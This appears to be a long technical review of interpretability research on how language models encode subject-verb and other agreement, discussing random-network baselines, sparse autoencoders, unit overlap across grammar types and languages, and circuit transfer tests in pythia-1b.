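A comparison with random networks is a stricter test for some methods than for others. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. An analysis of a neural network fails in the same way if it finds a convincing explanation in a system with no relevant mechanism.

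Conneau and colleagues in 2018 and Hewitt and Manning in 2019 noticed this problem with probes well before the experiments on overlap. They found that probes could recover linguistic information surprisingly well from networks with random weights. A probe can do this because every word still has its own vector. If "terrible" always produces the same random numbers, a classifier can learn that those numbers go with negative reviews.

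*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments that show how much the choice of baseline matters. In the first, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's average activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly initialised versions. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so training probably had some effect that the test couldn't confirm.

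In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is available from the identity of the word alone and survives a pass through random layers.

The third experiment tested whether a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of pythia-160m. The random versions kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The figure fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. If the embeddings had also been random, the experiment could not have shown that the trained embeddings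 already contained most of this information.

A similar design would be useful for agreement. The trained embeddings of "farmer" and "farmers" may already differ in a way common to many nouns. If a network with these embeddings and random layers showed substantial overlap, the overlap would come from how the model encodes individual words. A completely random network would not reveal this, because its embeddings contain no information about grammatical number.

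Agreement effects pass the comparison with a randomly initialised network, which many probes fail. A probe can succeed even when the network's output is meaningless, but the total effect depends on that output, and an untrained network has not learned to prefer the right verb. This makes causal scores better evidence than probe accuracy. The comparison provides little evidence about overlap, however, because overlap doesn't depend on the size of the effects.

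*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the correction of such false positives "a low bar". One reason is that networks often contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. In the paper's simplest example, two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, but setting A to 0 when X is 1 does not, because B is still 1. The measured importance of A therefore depends on the direction of the swap.

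For mediation analysis, this means that an NIE can be accurate without identifying where the model computes agreement. A comparison with random weights doesn't help, because it tests whether the effect comes from training, not whether another set of neurons could have produced the same behaviour. The suggested remedy is to try more kinds of interventions. In the example, setting A and B separately to both 0 and 1 shows that each can affect the output, whereas removing one neuron at a time would make both seem irrelevant.

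*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes proposed for these problems, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to researchers who would blame particular methods and expect better ones to solve the problems. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. A list of high-effect neurons can be a useful starting point before anyone has run 20 random networks, as long as the researcher doesn't yet present the overlap as evidence of an abstract rule.

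### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Sparse autoencoders are a common alternative to studying individual neurons. These small networks are trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of components, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a meaningful feature. To check this, they often ask a language model to describe the text that activates a latent, then test whether the description predicts where else the latent is active.

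Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the activations of the finished models and of three random versions:

- the original weights from before training
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
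- new random weights of this kind in every layer, but with the trained embeddings.

As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained one. In Pythia-6.9b, the trained and random models' scores overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random models therefore seem to score well because each word has a consistent vector, which even random layers largely preserve. If different sentence structures are tested with the same nouns and verbs, their neuron lists could overlap for a similar reason.

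Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish the trained model from the random ones with a simple measure of how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. At every layer of the random models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The accuracy of the descriptions didn't reflect this difference because "responds to the word *small*" can be just as accurate as a description of an abstract concept.

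For agreement neurons, the equivalent measure is how consistent their effect is across nouns and verbs. An average NIE can hide differences between words. In a random network, the effects should vary arbitrarily from word to word.

Some studies have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by the accuracy of the descriptions, and by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare, whereas many concepts in language appear in only a few sentences. They also found a clearer gap in their own smaller models.

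Heap and colleagues show in their experiments that a good average score is not enough evidence that autoencoders learn anything from training. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from it.

Random networks that kept the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than networks with the weights from before training did, especially in larger models. Studies of agreement would therefore have a stronger baseline if they matched the random weights to the trained model's scale, layer by layer. Even these networks would lack individual outlier neurons, because the random weights have the same distribution for every coordinate of a layer.

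### Randomising the method instead of the model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction in the space of activations. In two versions, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the decoder was trainable, but each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

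In the main comparison, these restricted autoencoders performed about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, on how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding single latents that match a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in the model's output without affecting others.

The version with the flexible decoder did best on most measures, but it is less random than it sounds. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates per layer, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any given direction perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With completely fixed components, the scores for changing facts fell to about 0.57 to 0.63, compared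 with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. For one type of autoencoder, the share of variation it reconstructed fell from 0.85 to about 0.6. Learning the directions and the activity patterns helps, but autoencoders can get substantial scores on the common measures without it.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations they built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as proof that the method can't work.

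They suggest that the large number of latents inflates the scores for matching a known concept. With 73,728 to choose from, some will match the concept by chance. Choosing the top 30 neurons from thousands carries a similar risk, so a neuron's effect should also appear on prompts that weren't used to select it.

Randomising the method would also test whether individual neurons matter at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations among its baselines. A rotation keeps all the information in a layer but replaces its neurons with random directions, each a mixture of many neurons. By the same approximation as before, the effect of changing the activations along a direction r is about

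(r · Δz) × (r · g),

where Δz and g now stand for the changes and gradients of the whole layer. If both are the same in two structures, random directions will rank in the same order in each, just as neurons do, and the overlap will be 100%. If random directions in a trained model overlap as much as its neurons, the structures may well share an encoding of number, but there is nothing special about the individual neurons on the lists.

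## Does the sharing extend to other grammar and other languages?

Some English words besides verbs also have to match a noun in number. In determiner-noun agreement, a determiner matches the noun it introduces, as in "this book" and "these books". In anaphor agreement, a reflexive pronoun matches the noun it refers back to, as in "the girls hurt themselves". A model that encodes a noun's number once could use that encoding for all three kinds of agreement. Neurons that only make plural verbs more likely would not help with "these books", so a model that relied on such neurons should use quite different ones for each kind of agreement.

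### Agreement and the rest of English grammar

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared these three kinds of agreement with much of the rest of English grammar. They studied seven models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Google's Gemma-3-4B (2025), using BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns. BLiMP groups the patterns into 12 categories based on linguistic theory. For each pattern, they listed the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics.

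The lists were reliable. Lists made from two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the pattern. With the pairs divided into five sets of 200, between 21% and 84% of the selected units appeared on all five lists, whereas five random lists would almost never share even one unit.

The table shows the average overlap for each kind of agreement. Chance is 1%.

| Kind of agreement | With patterns of the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
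|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject-verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

In the other nine categories, patterns within a category shared between 2.1% (quantifiers) and 13.6% (ellipsis) of their units. Patterns involving quantifiers or irregular word forms shared slightly fewer units within their own category than with patterns from other categories. No unit in any model appeared on all 67 lists, although one in Gemma appeared on 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues concluded that these models have no general-purpose grammar units, but that agreement is a meaningful category for them.

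The rows of the first column are hard to compare because some categories have more varied patterns than others. The determiner-noun category has eight patterns, several of them nearly identical. Two of these have the highest overlap of any pair in the benchmark, 86%. Both test number agreement, and they differ only in whether the determiner or the noun changes to make the sentence ungrammatical. The anaphor category has two patterns, one for number and one for gender, so its 23.1% comes from a single comparison in each model.

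The subject-verb category has six patterns, two of which contain an attractor. Six of the 15 possible pairs therefore compare patterns without an attractor, and only the other nine provide much evidence about sharing across sentence structures. If those six pairs overlapped by 68.9%, like the determiner-noun patterns, the other nine would need to average only about 21% for the overall figure to be 40.3%. That would be no more than the overlap between subject-verb agreement and other kinds of agreement. The category average doesn't show whether this is the case.

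Overlap was also much lower when the test sentences came from different sources. The subject-verb lists from BLiMP shared about 6% to 18% of their units with subject-verb lists from three other benchmarks. This is significantly above chance, but the lowest overlap is no higher than that between subject-verb agreement and unrelated grammar within BLiMP. Part of the drop comes from the benchmark with only 40 pairs, whose lists are unreliable. Sentences in the other benchmarks differed from BLiMP's in length and in how they were built or collected, and the selected units may depend on such features too.

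### How much of the overlap is about agreement?

With shuffled labels, overlap was only 1.03%, so the method doesn't automatically select the same units. But the true chance level also depends on where in the network the units are. In a separate search of the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement mostly in the final layers. Those for ellipsis, quantifiers and several other categories were mostly in the first layers, and those for anaphor agreement were in both the first and final layers.

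If the lists in the main analysis are distributed across layers in a similar way, some of the contrast in the table comes from layers alone. Lists from different layers share fewer units than the 1% formula predicts. This could explain why one subject-verb pattern with an attractor shared only 0.05% of its units with a pattern involving questions, a twentieth of the supposed chance level. But two random lists confined to the last eighth of a model's layers would overlap by only 8%, so I doubt that layers explain all of the 22% to 23% overlap between subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement and the other kinds.

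The lexical control is a bigger problem. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took grammatical sentences from BLiMP and replaced the first noun or verb in each with another of similar length and frequency. They checked by hand that the new sentences were grammatical, then listed the units that best distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. On average, the agreement lists shared 13.3% of their units with these lexical lists.

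They point out that this overlap is somewhat lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, and infer that the agreement units respond primarily to syntax. But it is only two percentage points below the 15.3% for anaphor agreement. In GPT-2 XL, where each list has 768 units, that would be about 102 shared units compared with 117. This overlap is also higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammar. A replacement noun often fits its sentence badly, as in "the barrel laughs" instead of "the author laughs", so some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word, including a verb in the wrong form.

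The percentages don't show whether the units shared by two kinds of agreement also appear in the lexical lists. To find out, one could remove the lexical units from the agreement lists and measure the overlap again. If subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement still shared around 20%, the case for units specific to agreement would be much stronger.

Neither the 2025 version of the study nor the version published in July 2026 includes an untrained network. An untrained network would be a useful check on the split-half results, because the ungrammatical sentences for some patterns may always use particular words. For example, they might always contain "each" where the grammatical ones contain "a". These two words have different vectors even in a random network, so the method could select the same units from both halves of the data without any training. The shuffled-label control uses only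 grammatical sentences, so it can't detect this. The problem should be smaller for agreement if "is" and "are" are each right in about half of the pairs.

### What happens when the units are removed?

The table shows how much accuracy the models lost in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' ablation tests, in percentage points, averaged across all models and patterns.

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
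|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% of units set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% of units set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% of units set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The small difference at 5% is not strong evidence against the selected units. Removing a random 5% already does so much damage that it's hard for any selection to do much worse.

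The result for mean ablation is harder to interpret. Researchers normally replace each unit's activation with that unit's own average. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a single average over all units in all layers, so a unit could receive a value far from its usual one. In five of the models this average was close to zero, so the procedure was almost the same as zero ablation. The large rise in damage from ablating random units, from 1.68 to 5.82 points, therefore probably comes mainly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, where the two kinds of ablation gave less similar results. I would not treat the mean-ablation result as independent confirmation or a refutation of the zero-ablation results.

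The losses also varied widely between models. When the selected 1% of units were set to zero, Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.7, while the other five models lost 3.9 on average. DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.8 points, less than the average loss from random units across the seven models. Losses were not significantly larger for patterns with more reliable lists (r = 0.16).

The selected units may also include a few that are important for everything the model does. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise this objection to an earlier study that selected units by differences in activation, the approach that Kryvosheieva and colleagues adapted. Even small errors in the values of outlier units can ruin a model's performance. The shuffled-label control shows that such units aren't selected just because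 their activations are large, but one whose activation also differs slightly and consistently between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences could still be selected. Removing it would harm the model's performance in ways unrelated to grammar.

The ablations are good evidence that the lists for Gemma and Mistral contain units that matter for judging sentences, but weak evidence for the other models. They don't show that the damage is specific to grammar. They also provide little evidence about sharing, because the ablated lists include both shared and unshared units. A direct test would remove only the units that subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement share, then compare the damage to those two with the damage to something else, such as ellipsis. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of the shared units needs further causal tests.

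### Do circuits show the same pattern?

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead of lists of units. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to perform a task. Their circuits consist of attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the connections between them, called edges. To find one, they estimated how much each edge affects the output when the input changes, for example from "the keys on the cabinet" to "the key on the cabinet". They ranked the edges by the absolute size of the effect and kept just enough to reach a faithfulness of 85%, where

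faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on changed input) / (full model's score − score on changed input).

They scored the circuit by running the model on the original input while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from the changed input. Suppose the full model's preference for plural verbs is 0.8 after "the keys on the cabinet" and −0.7 after "the key on the cabinet". A circuit that scores 0.575 on the original input then has a faithfulness of (0.575 + 0.7)/(0.8 + 0.7) = 85%.

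They studied five models of 2 to 8 billion weights on two groups of tasks. The "formal" tasks require knowledge of language itself, such as subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun, and forming the plural of an invented word. The "functional" tasks use language for something else, such as tracking which object is in which box or naming a country's capital. Neuroscientists have argued that the human brain has a network for formal abilities but not functional ones. If language models are divided similarly, overlap should be high among formal tasks and low between formal and functional ones.

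The median IoU was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. If the circuits were of equal size, they would share about 26% and 20% of their edges, respectively. So formal tasks share slightly more edges with one another than with functional tasks, but not enough to suggest a common network for grammar. Formal tasks also had an average IoU of 0.09 with arithmetic and with repeating a random token, which suggests that most of the shared edges are useful for almost any task. Every circuit included every feed-forward block.

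This doesn't conflict with the finding that different kinds of agreement share units, because Hanna and colleagues asked a different question. Their formal tasks include using words like "ever" and knowing that roses are a type of flower. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found little overlap between patterns this different. Both studies are evidence against a set of components that handles all grammar. The findings would conflict only if agreement tasks shared no more components with each other than other formal tasks do, and Hanna and colleagues had only one task on subject-verb agreement.

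Grouping the tasks by their patterns of edge overlap put subject-verb agreement with the plurals of invented words and the task with "ever". Subject-verb agreement and the plurals both depend on number, which is consistent with a shared encoding of number. The "ever" task doesn't depend on number, and the choice between "he" and "she", which does involve agreement, was not in this group. So the circuits offer only partial support for agreement as a category.

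The two methods can also lead to different conclusions about the same mechanism. Two tasks may use the same connection between feed-forward blocks but different neurons inside them, so they share an edge but no neurons. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with individual neurons and found generally low IoUs. These circuits made up a far larger share of the model than the edge circuits, which raises the IoU expected by chance. If each contained a quarter of the neurons, two random circuits would have an IoU of 0.14.

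They found a clearer division when they tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. The median faithfulness was 0.11 when both tasks were formal, but only 0.01 or 0.05 when one was formal and the other functional, depending on which task supplied the circuit. These values are all low, but grouping tasks by which circuits performed them best put all five formal tasks together. With whole heads and blocks as the components, the circuits for subject-verb agreement and for "ever" performed each other's task relatively well. Overlap counts every edge equally, but this test gives more weight to the edges that matter most, so two circuits can share few components and still have important ones in common.

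### Units for agreement or for grammaticality?

The units shared by different kinds of agreement might just respond to whether a sentence is grammatical. The low overlap with other grammar suggests that most of the top 1% of units do not. But Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found evidence that 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights encode grammaticality in a general way. They averaged a model's activations over grammatical sentences, subtracted the average over ungrammatical ones, and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences. A direction found with one kind of error also worked for many other kinds, and to some extent for other languages.

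These findings are compatible because a direction can combine small differences in thousands of units. Suppose any grammatical error shifts each of a layer's 3,072 units by a tenth of a standard deviation, and each kind of error also shifts a different 1% of units by half a standard deviation. With 1,000 sentences in each group, the general shift gives a unit a t-statistic of about 2.2, while the specific shift gives about 11. The lists would then contain only the units with specific shifts, so they would barely overlap. But adding up the general shifts along one direction would separate the groups by about 5.5 standard deviations if the units varied independently, enough to classify nearly every sentence correctly. Low overlap between lists therefore doesn't rule out a common encoding spread across many units.

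In *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) measure how specific a model's activity is to one kind of error. They subtract a layer's activations for the ungrammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair from those for the grammatical one. Their Syntactic Sensitivity Index is the average similarity of these differences within a grammatical category minus their average similarity to other categories. The index is a poor measure of sharing because a model that encoded every error identically would score zero, and so would a model that encoded errors at random.

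Duan and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models and found that the index, which measures how consistently activations differ, stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens of training and then rose. Conventional probes did not perform significantly better on the fully trained model than on the untrained one. The index can therefore detect an effect of training that a probe misses.

Duan and colleagues also compared two models trained from different random weights and found that their top neurons overlapped by 1.5% on average. They concluded that the models implement similar syntax with distinct circuits. But the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so low overlap is not evidence that the circuits differ unless one first matches neurons by what they do.

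### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

Mueller and colleagues had already found some sharing between English and French, though much less than between structures in one language. In 2022, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues reported neurons that carry the same grammatical information in several languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of shared encodings in more recent models.

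Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their English analysis in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma. The average split-half overlap was 66% in Russian and 82% in Chinese, compared with Gemma's 83% in English. The table lists the overlap for each kind of agreement, and chance is again 1%.

| Kind of agreement | Same kind | Other agreement, same language | Other grammar, same language | English agreement | Other English grammar |
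|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian: anaphor | 45.9% | 26.3% | 16.6% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Russian: noun phrase | 39.3% | 26.3% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| Russian: floating quantifier | 25.1% | 24.3% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Russian: subject-predicate | 21.4% | 22.3% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Chinese: anaphor number | 31.8% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Chinese: classifier-noun | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
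| Chinese: anaphor gender | 8.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

As in English, kinds of agreement in Russian share more units with each other than with other grammar, but the contrast is weaker. Subject-predicate agreement, the closest equivalent of English subject-verb agreement, shares slightly more units with other kinds of agreement than its own patterns share with each other. We would expect this if number, person and gender agreement between subject and predicate all used resources common to agreement in general. The lower split-half overlap in Russian may also have reduced the figures.

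The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that different types of agreement draw on overlapping units in Chinese too. Overlap between different types is between 0.5% and 2.5%, which is close to chance, and only patterns of the same type clearly share units. I don't think this counts against an abstract representation, because the Chinese tests cover quite different rules. Chinese verbs don't change with their subject. A classifier, the word that links a number to a noun, depends on things like the noun's shape and whether it refers to something living, so there is little reason to expect a model to use the same units for classifiers as for pronoun gender.

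Agreement in Russian and English shared 10.0% of units on average, roughly twice the overlap between Russian agreement and other English grammar. For Chinese and English, the average overlap was 2.2%, mostly from classifiers. Sharing between languages seems to depend on whether their rules are similar, not on whether linguists call both rules agreement.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, using sentences on subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. Overlap ranged from zero, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 71.8% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian. Among 57 languages with complete syntactic data, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs.

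The reported p-value of 7.9 × 10⁻⁸⁴ is far too small because the calculation treats the pairs as independent, although each language appears in dozens of them. Randomly reassigning the syntactic descriptions to the languages and recalculating the correlation would give a fairer test. The result would probably still be significant, but similar syntax might not be the explanation, because languages such as Czech and Serbo-Croatian also have many similar words and verb endings. Researchers would have to compare languages with similar syntax but different vocabulary to know which similarity matters.

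### Attention heads in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared attention heads across 29 languages in six multilingual models. Their prompts, translated into each language, asked for a verb form directly, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". They ran the prompt with one pronoun, replaced one head's output with its output for another pronoun, and measured the effect on the verb. They did this for every head to map which heads matter in each language. They then correlated the maps for pairs of languages, ignoring whether each effect was positive or negative.

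They used two scores. Target-logit recovery is the rise in the model's output score for the right form. A head could do well on it by making every form of the verb more likely. Minimal-pair recovery avoids this by comparing two forms:

recovery = (patched difference − original difference) / (target difference − original difference),

where each difference is the right form's score minus the wrong form's. Suppose the model should switch from "speak" to "speaks". If the difference is −2 with "I", 3 with "he", and −1 after replacing one head's output, that head recovers (−1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 20% of the contrast.

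Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, correlations averaged 0.59 under minimal-pair recovery and were lower and more variable under target-logit recovery. Gidi and colleagues concluded that languages share most in the part of the computation that chooses between verb endings. Correlations were somewhat higher for changes of person, such as "I" to "you" (0.69), than for a change from "he" to "they" (0.54), which is the contrast closest to the number agreement in the English experiments.

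In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, verbs don't change with the subject in these tests, and these languages' maps were much less similar to those of the 24 other languages. English marks only the third person singular, so it falls in between. In all six models, its maps were more similar to those of the 24 languages when the contrast required a different English verb form, as in "I speak" and "he speaks", than when it did not, as in "I speak" and "you speak".

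We would expect this if the models reused heads for agreement when a language requires it. But when the verb form stays the same, changing the pronoun may hardly affect the verb's score, and the map would then be mostly noise. A noisy map correlates weakly with every other map, whichever heads the model uses. Comparing maps from two halves of the English prompts would show whether the maps without a change of verb form are reliable enough to reveal similarity.

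Gidi and colleagues also checked whether heads on the top-20 lists of two languages attend to the same parts of the prompt. They divided each head's attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and found an average similarity of 0.93 between languages. A figure this high is easy to reach with only three categories. In languages with agreement, the average head put 29% of its attention on the pronoun and 69% on other words, compared with 18% and 76% in languages without it. The cosine similarity between these two average profiles is 0.98, although Gidi and colleagues call the difference a stark contrast.

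They followed a smaller model, BLOOM-1.7B, from 1,000 to 300,000 training steps, but did not test an untrained network. The similarity between languages tended to rise during training, so the architecture alone is unlikely to explain the similarity. Noisier maps early in training could have contributed to the rise.

Every prompt in the experiment puts the pronoun directly before the verb, so the results don't show whether the same heads carry number past an attractor in different languages. The experiment also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, where Kryvosheieva and colleagues found most of the units for agreement.

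## Do neurons found in one structure control agreement in another?

Overlap counts shared neurons without showing how much they matter. A neuron on both lists could encode number in opposite ways in the two structures. Suppose it takes the value 3 for a plural subject before a prepositional phrase and −3 for a plural subject before a relative clause. If later layers account for the change in sign, the neuron has a high NIE in both structures and counts as shared, although the model encodes number differently in each.

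A transfer test addresses both problems by finding the important components using one structure, then changing them in sentences with another structure and measuring the effect on the verb. Taking the new values from sentences with the tested structure shows whether the same components matter there. If they come from a different structure, the test also shows whether the same values stand for singular and plural in both. The neuron in the example would fail this stricter test, because its plural value from a sentence with a prepositional phrase would push the model towards the singular verb after a relative clause.

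Yao and colleagues ran both versions of the test on pythia-1b in 2026.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Their scores for necessity and sufficiency use the agreement gap G, the average over sentences of

log [P(verb form that fits the original subject) / P(other form)].

The gap should become negative once the researcher has swapped the subject's number. The two scores are

necessity = (G original − G ablated) / G original

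sufficiency = (G original − G patched) / (G original − G swapped).

As before, ablated components have their average values, and patched ones have their values from the sentence with the swapped subject.

On sentences like "the guard near the doctors", pythia-1b has a gap of 3.48, so the right verb form is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Ablating the circuit that Yao and colleagues found reduces the gap to 0.76, which makes the right form only about twice as likely. The circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. Swapping the subject moves the gap to −3.48, while patching the circuit moves it to −2.29, which makes the wrong form for the original subject about ten times as likely as the right one. The circuit's sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. When the original and swapped gaps are equally large, any sufficiency above 50% reverses the model's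 average preference.

### What the 18 neurons and the attention head do

The circuit consists of one attention head and 18 feed-forward neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12 (the model's 16 layers are numbered from 0). The head, in layer 13, carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb. The other eight neurons act at that word, in layers 14 and 15, and change the probabilities of the verb forms.

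The ten subject neurons detect plurals. Yao and colleagues measured them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 words that aren't nouns. One neuron in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on both singular nouns and other words, and the other nine behaved similarly. These neurons therefore indicate a singular subject only by not activating. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found a similar asymmetry with sparse autoencoders. When they removed plural features from a plural subject in Pythia-70M, the model switched to singular verbs, whereas the corresponding singular features had less effect on the verb. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

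The head alone is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient. Its output has 256 dimensions, but Yao and colleagues found a single direction that had as much effect on agreement as the whole output. Patching the remaining 255 dimensions had almost no effect. So on sentences with a prepositional phrase, the head carries grammatical number as roughly one quantity, which is higher for one number than the other.

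Three of the eight readout neurons support agreement. One is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", and two are active after singular subjects and promote "is", "was" and "has". The other five oppose agreement, and ablating all five increases the gap by 25%. Ranking neurons by signed effect would miss them.

Yao and colleagues built this circuit partly by hand. They began with neurons that ranked highly under Relevance Patching, added a few they had found with another method, then removed three of the resulting 21 because these had little effect. They acknowledge that this involved several judgement calls and that a smaller or better circuit may exist.

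The circuit also covers only one route through the model. It leaves out a weaker head in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition, both of which carry some information about number. It also omits the feed-forward block in layer 0, which may be where the model first identifies "guards" as plural. The circuit doesn't explain why the layer-13 head carries the number of "guard" rather than that of "doctors", which is the part of the task that requires some information about sentence structure.

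Within its layers and word positions, though, the circuit is nearly complete. All the feed-forward neurons there, together with the head, are 83% necessary and 88% sufficient. The circuit uses roughly one in 6,000 of those neurons and scores only about five points lower. When Yao and colleagues left the circuit unchanged and gave all the other neurons values from unrelated sentences, the gap was 3.68 if the subjects of those sentences had the same grammatical number and 3.54 if they didn't.

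### Testing the circuit on new structures

Yao and colleagues chose the components using only sentences with a prepositional phrase. They then tested these components on three other structures and on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They wrote versions of the WikiText sentences with the subject switched between singular and plural.

| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
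|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Simple agreement | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The components control the verb after both kinds of relative clause about as well as they do in the sentences used to find them, which is much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than overlap between lists of components. The artificial sentences all use the same 16 subject nouns and six verb forms, but this shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, sufficiency was still 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms.

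The ten subject neurons contribute less to this evidence than the rest of the circuit. As in GPT-2, the activations at the subject are the same whatever follows, so these neurons can't behave differently in different structures. The scores also hardly depend on them, because when the head receives its value directly from the swapped sentence, that value overrides any effect the subject neurons would have had through the head. The scores therefore mainly measure the head and the readout neurons, which is useful because these act after the model has read the words that distinguish the structures.

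The relative clauses are easier than those in some earlier experiments. The noun inside them is always singular, so it is an attractor only when the subject is plural. The verb inside is in the past tense, as in "liked", and doesn't change with its subject, so the model never has to track two agreement relations at once, as it does in "the farmer that the parents love confuses". The WikiText sentences mostly have a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "the origins of Imagism are", so they test new words more than new structures.

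### Moving values from one structure to another

In the stricter version of the test, Yao and colleagues inserted the circuit's activations from one sentence into another whose subject had the opposite number. The table shows sufficiency for most combinations.

| Source of the values | Into prepositional phrase | Into subject relative | Into object relative | Into simple agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
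| Prepositional phrase | 84% | 78% | 72% | 85% |
| Subject relative | 97% | 89% | 82% | 93% |
| Simple agreement | 59% | 58% | 53% | 78% |

Values from a subject relative clause control the verb after a prepositional phrase even better than values from another sentence with a prepositional phrase. This rules out the same components using opposite codes in the two structures.

Neuron values taken from simple agreement have a weak effect on other structures. They move the gap after a prepositional phrase from 3.48 to only about −0.6, which makes the verb form that doesn't fit the subject just under twice as likely as the one that does. Values from another sentence with a prepositional phrase make it more than ten times as likely.

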